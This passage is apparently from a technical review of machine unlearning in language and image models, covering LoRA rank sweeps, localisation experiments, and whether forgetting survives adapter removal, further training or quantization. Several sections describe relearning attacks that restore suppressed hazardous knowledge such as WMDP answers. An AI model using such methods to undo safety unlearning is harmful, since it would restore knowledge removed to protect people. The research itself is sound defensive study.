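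Consider a learner that places a threshold at the smallest positive example. One dataset has positive examples at 3 and 7, and another has them at 3 and 9. The learner returns 3 for both. If the example at 3 is deleted, retraining gives 7 for the first dataset and 9 for the second. A forget-only algorithm receives the same model and the same deletion request in both cases, so it cannot return the right threshold for both. To handle this deletion correctly, the model would also have had to store the second-smallest positive example.

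Radić and colleagues calculate how much extra information this can take. For $n$ examples drawn in a particular way from $N$ possible positions, the ordinary threshold contains $\log_2(N/n)$ bits of information about the dataset. Exact unlearning of up to $m$ examples, where $m$ is at most half of $n$, requires at least

$$m\log_2(N/n)$$

bits. With 1,000 examples and 1,024,000 positions, the threshold contains 10 bits, but being able to delete any 100 examples requires at least 1,000. For some other learners the gap is wider. In one construction with ridge regression, the fitted coefficients are zero for every dataset and so contain no information, yet supporting single deletions from 800 examples requires about 158 bits.

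These bounds do not set a minimum number of trainable parameters. In the threshold example, the correct update changes a single number, and the difficulty is knowing its new value. Access to the retained data would supply the missing information, but making more parameters trainable would not. The bounds therefore do not apply to gradient difference and other methods that use the retain set during unlearning. They matter more for plain gradient ascent, which uses only the forget set, although Radić and colleagues have not calculated them for modern language models.

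## What experiments that vary the number of trainable parameters show

A successful unlearning run puts an upper limit on the number of trainable parameters the task needs. If the run trained 0.3% of the model's parameters, the minimum for that task is 0.3% or less. A failed run is harder to interpret, because the loss, the learning rate or the length of training may have caused the failure, rather than too few trainable parameters.

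Several teams have varied the rank of an adapter, usually to choose a setting for their own method, and their results seem to conflict. As rank increased, forgetting improved with two methods for language models, but it collapsed at a high rank with a third and hardly changed with a method for image generators.

### LUNE at ranks 2 to 32

Liu and colleagues tested LUNE, which trains a model on false answers, at ranks 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. They used Llama-2-7B for the private facts in KnowUnDo, and Mistral-7B for EDU-RELAT, RWKU and TOFU. On all four datasets, a higher rank generally made the model forget more and keep more of its general performance. Most of the gain came between ranks 2 and 16, and rank 32 added little. Liu and colleagues plot these results without giving exact figures.

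The adapters cover the four attention matrices and two of the three MLP matrices in each layer. On Llama-2-7B, this comes to about 2 million parameters per unit of rank, so the sweep ran from 4 million trainable parameters (0.06%) at rank 2 to 64 million (0.96%) at rank 32. The gains levelled off near 0.48%. The percentages for Mistral-7B are almost the same.

The weaker results at ranks 2 and 4 seem unlikely to come simply from a shortage of parameters, which is how Liu and colleagues explain them. Their largest dataset has 13,000 examples, so even the rank-2 adapter has about 300 trainable parameters per example. In Li and colleagues' work on intrinsic dimension, a network needed about 3.8 parameters to memorise each random label. A false sentence contains more information than a label chosen from ten, but probably not 80 times as much.

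The small adapters may have had too few directions to work with, or they may have learned too slowly. LUNE sets $\alpha$ equal to $r$, so the scale $\alpha/r$ is 1 at every rank. Adam's first step moves each entry of $B$ by about the learning rate $\eta$, which to first order lowers the loss by

$$\eta\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sum_{j=1}^{r}\left|(GA^\top)_{ij}\right|$$

for each adapted matrix, where $G$ is the gradient for the full matrix. The sum has $dr$ terms. If the entries of $A$ come from the same distribution at every rank, a rank-16 adapter starts out learning about eight times as fast as a rank-2 adapter. (With $\alpha$ fixed, the scale would cancel this advantage.) Liu and colleagues list a single learning rate, 0.0002, for all ranks. But their runs lasted 30 to 50 epochs, which gave the small adapters time to catch up, so speed may explain only part of the gap.

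The training examples also had a large effect. On RWKU, 88.5% of prompts no longer produced the answer to be forgotten after training on plainly false statements. This fell to 78.0% with hedged statements, such as one that Paris may not always count as France's capital, and to 65.3% with loosely related remarks. The share of general performance retained also fell, from 93.7% to 89.4%. An experimenter using poor examples could easily conclude, mistakenly, that the adapter was too small.

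### Recover-to-Forget at ranks 2 to 16

The same team found a similar improvement with rank for a method that uses its adapter quite differently. In *Recover-to-Forget*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) try to follow the full model's gradient without computing it. They reword the question to be forgotten in five ways, compute a LoRA adapter's gradient for each version, and average the results. A separate network then estimates the full gradient from this average, having learned to do so on a smaller model with 3 billion parameters. The method takes one step along the estimated gradient.

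The rank sweep used Mistral-7B and four benchmarks: RWKU, WMDP, MUSE and WaterDrum, a synthetic set of questions and answers. Forgetting increased with rank on all four, most steeply on MUSE and WaterDrum. General performance barely changed on those two and fell slightly on RWKU and WMDP. Ranks 8 to 12 were enough to get most of the extra forgetting, while general performance stayed within about 1.5 points of the original model's.

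These ranks can't be converted into trainable fractions, so the sweep doesn't show how small a trainable adapter can be. In the published algorithm, the final step changes the weights of the full model whatever the adapter's rank. The rank only determines how much of the gradient the estimating network receives. While $B$ is still zero, the adapter's gradient is $GA^\top$, which measures $G$ along $r$ input directions. For a matrix with 4,096 input directions, rank 2 covers 0.05% of them and rank 16 covers 0.4%. Measuring more directions should give a better estimate of the gradient, so forgetting could improve with rank even if the change needed for unlearning had a rank of only 1.

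### O3 at ranks 4 to 128

*On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested the widest range of trainable parameter counts. Its method, O3, handles deletion requests that arrive one after another and needs no retain set. O3 trains a single LoRA adapter to give refusals or random labels in place of the right answers. A separate detector compares each incoming question with the forgotten material and sets how strongly the adapter acts.

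In the rank sweep, Gao and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to forget biology, physics, chemistry and economics in turn, using questions from ScienceQA, a science test. They count 20 million trainable parameters at rank 8, which matches an adapter on all seven matrices in each layer, so the count appears to leave out the detector. The table gives the model's accuracy on the forget questions after each unlearning request, where lower is better, and its accuracy on retained questions after the last one.

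| Rank | Trainable fraction | Forget, request 1 | Forget, request 2 | Forget, request 3 | Forget, request 4 | Retain, request 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.15% | 4.2% | 0.6% | 10.8% | 14.1% | 87.6% |
| 8 | 0.30% | 7.3% | 3.1% | 5.5% | 16.3% | 90.8% |
| 16 | 0.59% | 12.4% | 0.4% | 1.9% | 8.3% | 88.5% |
| 32 | 1.2% | 12.8% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| 64 | 2.4% | 12.2% | 4.8% | 12.3% | 15.0% | 90.1% |
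| 128 | 4.7% | 13.2% | 30.7% | 42.1% | 46.7% | 90.4% |

The smallest adapter forgot the most on the first request, and ranks 16 and 32 forgot the most by the fourth. These differences may be due to chance, because in another of the paper's experiments, what appears to be the same rank-8 set-up had an accuracy of 9.3% on the forget questions after the fourth request, 7 points below the figure in the table. Only the failure at rank 128 is clearly larger than this variation.

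Gao and colleagues conclude that unlearning becomes more difficult at high ranks. But rank 128 worked about as well as ranks 16 to 64 on the first request, so its size alone cannot explain the failure. From the second request on, O3 adds a penalty that discourages the adapter from reusing the output directions it used for the previous request:

$$0.1\,\lVert B_{t-1}^\top B_t\rVert_F^2.$$

Here $B_t$ is the adapter's output matrix during request $t$, and $B_{t-1}$ is the matrix from the previous request. Each request starts from the previous adapter, so $B_t$ initially equals $B_{t-1}$ and overlaps it completely. The product has $r^2$ entries, or 64 at rank 8 and 16,384 at rank 128. If the columns of $B$ have similar lengths at both ranks, the initial penalty is between 16 and 256 times as large at rank 128, depending on how much the columns overlap one another.

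The penalty may therefore have outweighed the forgetting loss. A run at rank 128 with a smaller penalty weight would test this. Gao and colleagues tried weights from 0 to 0.2, but apparently only at their default rank of 8.

General performance hardly depended on rank. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, stayed between 78.2% and 79.0% at every rank and after every request. The detector may largely explain this, since it is meant to weaken the adapter on unrelated questions. By the published formula, however, the adapter's strength never falls below half, so either the formula contains a misprint or unrelated questions still get half of the adapter's effect. An ordinary adapter, which acts on every question, might harm general performance more at some ranks than at others.

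### UnHype at ranks 1 to 12

LoRA rank mattered little in an experiment on image generators. *UnHype* (Wójcik, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) trains a hypernetwork, a network that produces the weights for another network. The hypernetwork uses a numerical summary of each user prompt to produce a LoRA adapter for that prompt. The adapter steers the image towards a harmless replacement if the prompt mentions a forgotten concept, and should otherwise have almost no effect.

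Wójcik and colleagues removed ten classes of object from Stable Diffusion 1.4 at once, including churches, golf balls and a fish called the tench. They then measured how often an image classifier still recognised the removed class in the generated images:

| Adapter rank | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed classes still recognised | 6% | 8% | 5% | 4% | 5% |

A score for how well images matched unrelated prompts was about 30.6 at every rank. Results for individual classes varied more, but without a clear trend. For the tench, the classifier's accuracy was 14%, 35%, 26%, 6% and 22% as the rank rose.

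This system can have many trainable parameters even when the adapter is rank 1. Training changes the hypernetwork, whose last layer needs a separate set of weights for each number in the adapter. If the layer before it has 500 units, each of those numbers takes 500 trainable weights to produce.

The adapter also changes from prompt to prompt, so churches and golf balls can each have their own rank-1 change. An ordinary rank-1 adapter would have to use a single direction per matrix for all ten classes. The experiment therefore suggests that one direction per matrix can be enough to redirect one concept at a time, but it does not show that a fixed rank-1 adapter could remove all ten.

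Wójcik and colleagues also used rank 1 to suppress nudity in Stable Diffusion. Over a large set of test prompts, the number of exposed body parts found by a detector fell from 743 to 8. They chose rank 6 for a hypernetwork that removes 100 celebrities. They did not report comparing ranks for either task, so their choice of rank 6 does not show that removing 100 people requires a higher rank.

### Why the rank sweeps disagree

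LUNE and O3 are the relevant comparison, because Recover-to-Forget and UnHype use rank for something other than the number of trainable parameters. From rank 4 to rank 32, the range they share, LUNE's results improved while O3's showed no steady trend.

The two methods teach different kinds of answers, which may explain part of this difference. LUNE teaches a separate false answer for every fact, while O3 can teach the same refusal for every question. In the single-layer calculation, a shared refusal needs only rank 1, but unrelated answers need more. This fits O3's success at rank 4 and LUNE's gains at higher ranks. The explanation is uncertain, however, because O3 sometimes trains on random labels and the two methods use different datasets and learning rates.

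The rank needed also depends on how success is tested. Raising ReGLU's rank to 32 clearly helped on TOFU, but rank 16 gave most of the benefit on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. A higher rank may help more on TOFU because its test is stricter, requiring the model to match a retrained one.

A rank sweep at one learning rate can't distinguish these explanations from differences in training speed. It would be fairer to tune the learning rate for each rank and compare the adapters at equal utility. The published settings for LUNE and O3 don't include separate learning rates for different ranks.

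### Training 1.28% or 99.73% of a face-recognition model

In *FG-OrIU*, Feng, Tu and colleagues (2026) compare methods that train very different fractions of a model. Their face-recognition model could identify 100 people and had to forget 5, 10, 50 or 90 of them. Every method froze the final classification layer. Most of the older methods trained everything else, or 99.73% of the parameters. The FG-OrIU method and an earlier one, GS-LoRA, trained only 1.28%, using LoRA adapters.

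These are some of the resulting accuracies, in per cent:

| Method | Trainable fraction | Forget, 5 people | Retain, 5 people | Forget, 50 people | Retain, 50 people | Forget, 90 people | Retain, 90 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 70.9 | 73.9 | 74.9 | 72.5 | 73.9 | 72.3 |
| DER++ | 99.73% | 0.0 | 68.6 | 0.0 | 56.8 | 0.0 | 52.5 |
| SCRUB | 99.73% | 0.0 | 64.9 | 0.0 | 58.7 | 0.0 | 9.0 |
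| LIRF | 50.66% | 55.1 | 67.7 | 35.6 | 59.0 | 3.1 | 44.3 |
| GS-LoRA | 1.28% | 0.0 | 71.2 | 0.0 | 68.1 | 0.0 | 73.6 |
| FG-OrIU | 1.28% | 0.0 | 72.7 | 0.0 | 73.5 | 0.0 | 77.2 |

Training 1.28% of the parameters was enough to bring accuracy on the forgotten faces to essentially zero, even when the model had to forget 90 people. The small adapters did not show the difficulty with larger forget sets that Zhong and colleagues reported for language models. But the tasks differ greatly, because the face model only has to stop assigning images to certain classes, whereas a language model may need a new answer to each question.

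The fraction of parameters trained did not determine how much a model forgot. LIRF trained half of the parameters and forgot the least, while methods that trained far more or far less reached zero.

The adapters' advantage on retained faces may come from a shortage of data. Feng and colleagues assume that only a small part of the original training data is available for unlearning. A new model they trained from scratch on the replayed data, for as many epochs as the other methods, identified only 11% of the remaining faces in the experiment with 50 forgotten people. With so little training, a method that changes almost every weight can easily damage what the model learned earlier, and freezing most of the weights helps protect it.

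The advantage was much smaller on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. After forgetting 20 of them, GS-LoRA scored 85.0% on the remaining classes and 0.1% on the forgotten ones. LwF, which had trained 99.73% of the face model's parameters, scored 85.2% and 0.9%. FG-OrIU scored slightly higher than both on the remaining classes, at 86.7%.

Each of these methods was run at only one trainable fraction, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the fraction from that of the method. The method alone can matter considerably. With the same 1.28% of parameters trainable, FG-OrIU kept 5.5 points more accuracy than GS-LoRA when forgetting 50 people. FG-OrIU identifies the main directions of the forget and retain features, then trains the adapter to disrupt the forget directions and preserve the retain directions.

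### Full models and adapters in language-model experiments

Recover-to-Forget makes a more direct comparison on Mistral-7B. Liu and colleagues used one wording of each target question and either the full gradient or the gradient for a rank-8 LoRA adapter. The full gradient removed the target answer for 80 to 85% of prompts, depending on the benchmark, and LoRA did so for 62 to 68%. LoRA kept 3 to 4 points more general performance, but this may be only because it forgot less. The comparison can't rule that out, because it has only one result per method on each benchmark.

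Averaging LoRA's gradient over several wordings improved forgetting by 6 to 7 points and reduced general performance by no more than half a point, with the same number of trainable parameters. Like LUNE's results with better false answers, this shows how much an adapter of fixed size can gain from better training data.

The complete Recover-to-Forget method removed the answer for 84 to 89% of prompts, more than the full-gradient baseline did. The method used five wordings while the baseline used one, which may explain the difference. Liu and colleagues did not test the true full gradient with all five wordings, so the method's estimated gradient may not be better than the true one.

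Gao and colleagues report that O3 did much better than methods that train all of Llama-2-7B. After three successive requests on TOFU, O3 had an accuracy of 15.5% on the forget set and 84.9% on the retain set. SOPO, which trains the model on refusals with a more elaborate optimiser, scored 34.5% and 80.2%. O3 trained 0.3% as many parameters as SOPO, without the ample retain data that SOPO had. But O3 also used a detector to limit when its adapter acted. Without a run that combines the detector with full fine-tuning, we can't attribute O3's better results to the small adapter.

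### Updating fewer of the existing weights

LoRA can change every entry of an adapted matrix, even at rank 1. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAGLE*, instead limited how many of a language model's existing weights could change. They trained with NPO on TOFU and updated only the weights that Wanda, a pruning method, identified as important to the model's general performance. Forgetting fell sharply as the share of weights being updated shrank, and there was a clear trade-off between forgetting and utility.

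Less forgetting is what one would expect if the learning rate stays the same. Suppose each trained weight moves by $\eta$ in the direction that most increases forgetting. To first order, one step then changes the forget loss by

$$\eta\sum_{i\in M}|g_i|,$$

where $M$ is the set of trained weights and $g_i$ is the gradient for weight $i$. If the choice of weights has nothing to do with the gradient, training a tenth of them produces about a tenth of the effect.

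Raising the learning rate tenfold would restore the effect, but the step's Frobenius norm would then be about 3.2 times as large as when all the weights are trainable. As with an update confined to a subspace, the larger change can do more damage. If damage grows with the square of the norm, the step would do about ten times as much.

Selecting the weights better reduces the problem. If a tenth of the weights account for half of the total gradient, training them gives half of the original effect rather than a tenth. Wanda does not select weights on this basis, because it does not use the forget set. Jia and colleagues therefore propose a score that estimates how much changing each weight would affect the forget loss while the model still performs well on the retain set. Any minimum fraction of existing weights that must be trained depends on how they are chosen.

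### Pruning before unlearning

Pruning can also remove weights from a model before unlearning starts. Jia and colleagues describe earlier work on image classifiers in which pruning brought the results of gradient-ascent unlearning closer to those of retraining. Pruning helped Mittal's vision transformer forget a class completely with LoRA.

Jia and colleagues argue that this benefit does not carry over directly to language models, since ordinary pruning selects weights without regard to what the model should forget. Their test with Wanda only partly supports this argument because, as they describe it, they used pruning to choose which weights NPO may update, rather than deleting the other weights and then unlearning with the smaller model.

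The two uses of pruning can have opposite effects. Deleting weights changes the model immediately and may erase some of the unwanted knowledge before unlearning begins, whereas freezing the same weights leaves that knowledge in place, and the remaining weights have to counteract it. A finding that pruning helps a classifier therefore need not contradict a finding that restricting updates hinders a language model.

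### The smallest successful adapters

None of these studies reports a minimum trainable fraction. The smallest fraction that worked in each study is an upper limit on that minimum, for a particular task and test. O3 reduced Llama-2-7B's accuracy on biology questions to 4.2% with 0.15% of the parameters trainable, though it also used a detector. GS-LoRA made a face-recognition model forget 90 people with 1.28% trainable. LUNE did worse at 0.06% than at higher fractions, but Liu and colleagues describe its performance at low ranks as competitive.

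These percentages can't be used to rank the tasks by difficulty, because they depend on model size. If the face-recognition model had 100 million parameters, 1.28% of them would be 1.3 million, far fewer than the 10 million in O3's rank-4 adapter.

The language-model sweeps also didn't come close to testing the smallest possible adapters. An adapter smaller than rank 1 on all seven matrices in each layer (0.04% of Llama-2-7B's parameters) would have to adapt fewer matrices or share parameters between them, as TinyLoRA does.

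## Does it matter which weights are trainable?

Many researchers look for the weights that store the unwanted knowledge and train only those, an approach called localisation. They hope that a small, well-chosen set of weights will be enough. If training a well-chosen 1% of the weights removed a fact as thoroughly as training a random 50%, the minimum trainable fraction would depend on which weights were chosen.

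A localised method scores the weights by how much they seem to matter for the forget set, then trains the top-scoring ones with an unlearning loss and freezes the rest. WAGLE works this way, and FILA uses a similar score to initialise an adapter. Localised methods are appealing because training only the part of the network that holds a fact should remove that fact at the source without affecting anything else.

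This reasoning can fail if the score picks the wrong weights, or if changing the weights that store a fact works no better than changing others. Experiments on ordinary models can't tell these two failures apart, because nobody knows where the fact is stored.

### Planting facts in known weights

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, got round this problem by choosing the storage place themselves. (They are a different team from the one behind MUSE.) They worked with the MLP in each layer, whose output is a weighted sum:

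$$M(x) = \sum_i m_i(x)\,v_i.$$

The value vectors $v_i$ are part of the model's weights, and $m_i(x)$ measures how strongly the input activates each one. Interpretability researchers often treat value vectors as where a language model stores facts.

Before planting anything, the team tested three published scoring rules, including WAGLE's. They used NPO to make two language models forget 10% of the TOFU authors, training only the 10% of value vectors that each rule selected (about 2.3% of all weights in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct). For a fair comparison, they used Wang and colleagues' weight mixing to trace how retention fell as forgetting rose. Training randomly chosen vectors instead gave a better trade-off than any of the three rules on both models.

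The rules might simply have picked badly, so the main experiment assumes perfect localisation:

1. Fine-tune a model on the retain authors only. This is the retrained model.
2. Pick 10% of the value vectors at random and train only those on the forget authors. Whatever the model learns about these authors must come from changes to these vectors.
3. Unlearn the forget authors by training either the same vectors ("oracle") or an equal number of others ("random").

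The table gives the area under the curve of retention against forgetting, where higher is better. WGA is a form of gradient ascent that puts more weight on tokens to which the model assigns high probability.

| Loss | Llama, random | Llama, oracle | OLMo2, random | OLMo2, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.609 | 0.605 |
| NPO | 0.625 | 0.619 | 0.638 | 0.639 |
| DPO | 0.497 | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.568 |
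| RMU | 0.506 | 0.502 | 0.437 | 0.439 |

Lee and colleagues also compared forget quality at the point where utility had fallen to 95% of its original value. Across both measures, the oracle did better in 9 of 16 comparisons, and no difference was close to statistical significance.

These losses may give too little guidance to exploit a good location, so Lee and colleagues trained the Llama model directly to reproduce the retrained model's MLP outputs in every layer. Training other value vectors worked about as well as training the ones that stored the facts. They conclude that the set of weights that must change is not strictly determined.

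The formula for the MLP shows how this can happen. Suppose planting the facts changed each vector in the target set $T$ by $\Delta_i$. Training a different set $R$ can cancel the effect if its changes $\delta_j$ satisfy

$$\sum_{j\in R} m_j(x)\,\delta_j \approx -\sum_{i\in T} m_i(x)\,\Delta_i$$

for the forget inputs, while adding up to almost nothing for the retain inputs. With over a thousand trainable vectors in an average layer, there are many ways to come close. But the vectors in $T$ are frozen, so every $\Delta_i$ is still there. Unlearning through other vectors can only suppress the planted facts. All of the team's measures depend on the model's outputs, so they can't distinguish this from removal.

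The experiment has other limits. A non-significant difference over five random seeds does not prove that the two regions are equally good. Neither region came close to TOFU's threshold for success, a forget quality of 0.05. The best average logarithm of forget quality was −8.6, far below log 0.05 in any usual base. Real models learn facts with all their weights trainable, so their knowledge may be arranged differently.

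### When the choice of weights changes the outputs

Results from image classifiers suggest the opposite. In *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization*, Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues (2024) score each weight by multiplying it by its gradient on the forget set, then select whole channels (feature detectors in a convolutional layer) with high scores. They reset the selected weights and train them again on the retain set.

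They tested this rule and two older ones on CIFAR-10, each with a budget of 16% of the weights. For every mask, they built a random one with the same structure and the same number of weights in each layer. A perfect method would match the retrained model's accuracy on the forget set, but all of these left it too high:

| Scoring rule | Excess forget accuracy, chosen weights | Excess forget accuracy, random weights |
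|---|---|---|
| CritMem | 13.3 points | 18.6 points |
| SalUn's rule | 8.3 points | 13.3 points |
| Torkzadehmahani and colleagues' rule | 2.9 points | 8.6 points |

If an excess of five points counts as success, 16% of the weights is enough with the new rule but not with its random counterpart. In this setting, then, the minimum fraction depends on how the weights are chosen. Training the chosen weights lowers test accuracy slightly more than training random ones, and the new rule's results vary. In another of the paper's experiments, with 15% of the weights trainable, it was 1.6 points below the retrained model instead of 2.9 above. Still, all three rules beat their random counterparts by at least five points.

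The training procedure may explain why location mattered here and not for Lee and colleagues. Resetting weights and retraining them on other data uses the forget set only to choose the weights, so if the choice is poor, nothing else in the procedure makes the model forget. NPO and similar losses train against the forget set at every step, so the model can learn to forget by changing whichever weights are trainable. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues also tested their rule with losses that use the forget set, and it still did better than the older rules, but they compared it with randomly chosen weights only when resetting.

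The evidence supports only the claim that, for some methods, fewer weights need to be trainable if they are chosen better. Neither study compared a chosen 1% of the weights with a random 50%.

### What SalUn's mask leaves in the features

A classifier can stop predicting a class but still recognise it internally. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (Habbati, Merlo and colleagues, 2026) tested for this after unlearning with SalUn, a popular localised method. SalUn trains only the weights with the largest gradients on the forget set, using random wrong labels for the forgotten class and correct labels for the other classes.

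The team made a small image classifier, ResNet-18, forget one class at a time. They kept the loss, learning rate and number of epochs fixed, and trained all the weights, a random half, the half chosen by SalUn, or a half chosen by Fisher information.

Every version brought accuracy on the forgotten class to zero. To test what information about the class remained in the models, the team averaged the internal features of five images from it and checked whether the features of its other images were closer to this average than to the averages for other classes. On CIFAR-10, this was true for 93.2% of images with SalUn's mask, 93.9% with the random mask and 93.6% with no mask, compared with 41.5% for the retrained model.

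This test was too noisy to compare the masks reliably on CIFAR-100, where even the retrained model scored about the same as the others. The results were clearer with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's features. The three versions differed by less than one point on both datasets. Unlike Lee and colleagues, the team used a statistical equivalence test, and the differences fell within the test's five-point margin.

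Habbati and colleagues attribute the result to the forget gradient being concentrated in the network's later layers. On CIFAR-10, before any mask is applied, about 92% of the gradient's squared size is in the last two of the network's four main stages and its output classifier. They argue that every mask therefore changes much the same part of the network.

Those parts of a ResNet-18 contain about 94% of its weights, so the 92% figure means that the gradient is spread roughly in proportion to the weights. The gradient of the random-label loss is somewhat more concentrated there, at about 99%. A random mask also selects about 94% of its weights from those parts. The masks may have similar effects mostly because the network has so few weights elsewhere.

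SalUn's mask also depended little on the class being forgotten. Masks for different classes overlapped with each other about as much as a class's mask overlapped with one computed from the retain set. Because SalUn selects much the same weights whatever the target, a random mask is a reasonable substitute.

In a more drastic test, the team froze the last stage and the classifier and trained only the remaining 24.8% of the weights. Forget accuracy still fell to between 0 and 4%, although training took longer. But on CIFAR-100, the five-image test recovered the class for 59.0% of images, compared with 25.5% with SalUn's mask. The choice of trainable weights greatly changed how the features were arranged, while making almost no difference to the outputs. The linear probe could still identify the class in both cases, so neither choice erased it.

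### Why training only the last layers falls short

Large gradients can also be a poor guide to which layers of a language model to train. In *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025) score each layer by the size of its gradient on the forget set. The scores rise sharply in the last two layers, but they report that training only those two gave poor unlearning. They suspect that the gradients there are large because these layers produce the output, not because they store the knowledge.

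The paper gives no figures for this result, and the learning rate may have been too low for so few weights. A related, more informative test used the team's method, KUnBR, which trains selected blocks of layers. Forget accuracy hardly fell when these were the blocks nearest the output, fell slightly with the blocks nearest the input, and fell most with the high-scoring blocks once the last layers had been excluded.

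This fits Torkzadehmahani and colleagues' finding that resetting only the layers nearest the output does little to make an image classifier forget. RMU lowered WMDP scores by training just three layers, so the small number of layers doesn't fully explain the weak forgetting.

KUnBR first trains the entire model with gradient difference, so it is not an example of unlearning with few parameters. It then takes six of eight blocks, puts each one back into the original model and trains it with everything else frozen, to prevent changes in other layers that would hide the knowledge. An attack that retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on part of the forget set raised its accuracy on the remaining WMDP questions from 29.2% to 38.8% after KUnBR, and from 30.5% to 62.4% after gradient difference alone. Freezing most of the model may therefore make forgetting more robust if it confines the change to the right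 layers.

### Training the components that look facts up

The strongest case for localisation comes from *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024), which divides the recall of a fact into two stages. When a model processes an athlete's name, for example, some MLPs in earlier layers look up the athlete's sport and add it to the internal activations. Later components extract the sport and turn it into an answer.

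Common localisation methods, such as causal tracing, measure how much each component affects the output. The team expected these methods to select the extraction stage, and changing only that stage would leave the fact in the activations. To find the lookup stage, they trained probes on each layer and chose the layers where the sport could suddenly be decoded.

They then trained three language models to replace the true sport of 16 or 64 athletes with a false one. Lookup, output-based and random localisation all trained the same number of parameters. On multiple-choice questions, a format absent from the training, models in which only the lookup components were trained gave the false sport over 40 percentage points more often than those trained with other localisations.

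The team also retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. Retraining recovered about 20% of the forgotten information after lookup training, compared with up to 63% after causal tracing. With the number of trainable parameters held equal, their location strongly affected how well the edit generalised and how well it survived retraining.

These results come mostly from editing facts, which gives the model a specific new answer to learn. The relearning result also comes from only one task. When the edits covered every athlete in a sport, the models relearned so easily that the methods couldn't be compared, and on a broader set of facts none of the models relearned anything.

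Probes on the early layers could still recover the true sport almost perfectly after training the components selected by causal tracing, but much less well after training the lookup components. This partly follows from the design, because training later components cannot change activations in earlier layers. The choice still matters, because other components may be able to learn to extract a fact that remains in the activations.

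### LACUNA and the missing control

The planted-fact experiment controls where the facts are stored but includes no attempt to recover them. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) made such an attempt in *LACUNA*. They trained OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of 1,200 invented people, divided into six groups. Each group's data could change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights, while ordinary text could change all of them. Three groups supplied the forget set and three the retain set.

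LACUNA scores localisation by the chance that a weight inside the forget groups' masks shows more sign of unlearning than a weight outside them, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. SimNPO, a variant of NPO that needs no reference model, scored between 0.51 and 0.52. Two methods built around localisation scored 0.50. SimNPO nevertheless made the model forget well, which supports Lee and colleagues' conclusion that a model can change its outputs without changing the weights that store the facts.

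Boglioni and colleagues compared these methods with an oracle that applies gradient difference only to the correct weights. After unlearning with the oracle, the larger model reproduced 1.6% of the tokens in the email addresses it was meant to forget, compared with 9.8% after SimNPO. The oracle also lowered MMLU accuracy by only 1.5 points, compared with 28.8 for SimNPO. But SimNPO was better at removing phone numbers. The model reproduced 1.1% of their tokens after SimNPO and 11.0% after the oracle.

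The team then fine-tuned each unlearned model on other people's data and prompted it repeatedly for the forgotten details. The oracle leaked the fewest email addresses, but no fewer phone or driver's licence numbers than SimNPO. MemFlex, one of the imprecise methods, leaked no phone numbers on the larger model.

Boglioni and colleagues take the email result as a sign that precise targeting makes forgetting more robust. But the oracle differs from the other methods in its loss as well as in which weights it trains, and they do not report a run with the same loss on a random mask of the same size. Lee and colleagues ran that control but no relearning attack. Combining the control with a relearning attack would show whether suppressed facts return more easily when the weights that store them stay frozen. The cancellation formula suggests that they should, because further training only has to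 disturb the cancelling vectors.

LACUNA also gives evidence on how many weights it takes to store data. With masks covering 1% or 2% of the weights, neither model memorised enough of the personal details to be useful, but 5% was enough. It made no significant difference whether the 5% was scattered weights or whole attention heads and MLP neurons. For learning these details under a fixed training plan, the share of weights therefore mattered more than which weights were chosen. The 5% figure does not set a minimum for unlearning, which may only need to suppress what the weights contain.

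### Weights that suit one loss and not another

Even if developers know where a model stores knowledge, they may not know which weights to train. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) selected equally large sets of weights for two closely related losses, NPO and SimNPO, on a task derived from TOFU. The two sets shared only about a quarter of their weights. A minimum trainable fraction found with one loss and the weights selected for it may therefore not apply to another loss.

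*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) finds that the components responsible for a skill can shift as training changes the weights, especially when the skill depends mainly on attention. A mask chosen before unlearning may therefore fit less well by the end. The selection also varies somewhat when the search is repeated from the same model. In *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), more than three quarters of the selected modules came from the same layers in every run, but the search sometimes selected one module instead of another with a similar role.

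Which directions in the activations change may matter more than which weights are trainable. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) finds that unlearning mostly alters the directions in which activations already vary most, and that these directions also recover most when an attacker retrains the model. The pattern held for four losses, both with full fine-tuning and with LoRA at ranks from 8 to 64. Training eight times as many adapter parameters did not shift the change to directions that were harder to restore.

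## Does forgetting done by few parameters last?

A rank-one change to a single layer is enough to teach a model to refuse a whole set of questions, while the weights that produced the old answers stay frozen. This forgetting may be temporary, since the old answers could return if someone removes the adapter, rounds the weights to save memory, or trains the model a little further.

### Separate and merged adapters

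A developer can keep a LoRA adapter as a separate file and load it on top of the original model, or merge it into the weights and save only the result. Both versions give essentially the same answers, but they differ in what someone with access to the files can recover.

Switching off a separate adapter restores the original model. This can be convenient for a hosted service that restricts hazardous knowledge, because it could use one set of weights to serve the public with the adapter on and approved researchers with it off.

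If a person asks a company to erase their data and the company's duty extends to the model's weights, a separate adapter is a poor way to comply. An adapter that only blocks the answers leaves the data's influence in those weights. The exception is data that the model learned only through an adapter, as in S3T.

Merging the adapter into the model changes the model's weights, but anyone who still has the adapter can subtract it and recover the original weights, apart from small rounding errors. To make the deletion permanent, the company would also have to destroy the adapter file and every copy of the original model. Even then, the merged weights may contain the data's influence in a suppressed form.

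Developers who release a model's weights have to merge the adapter. *RepSelect* points out that a release is irreversible, so developers can't patch a shallow edit afterwards. Users can quantize the model or train it further, and the merged change has to survive both.

### How rounding can undo unlearning

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, usually by rounding it to the nearest of a few allowed values. In a simple version with $N$ bits, the allowed values for a group of weights are multiples of

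$$\Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}.$$

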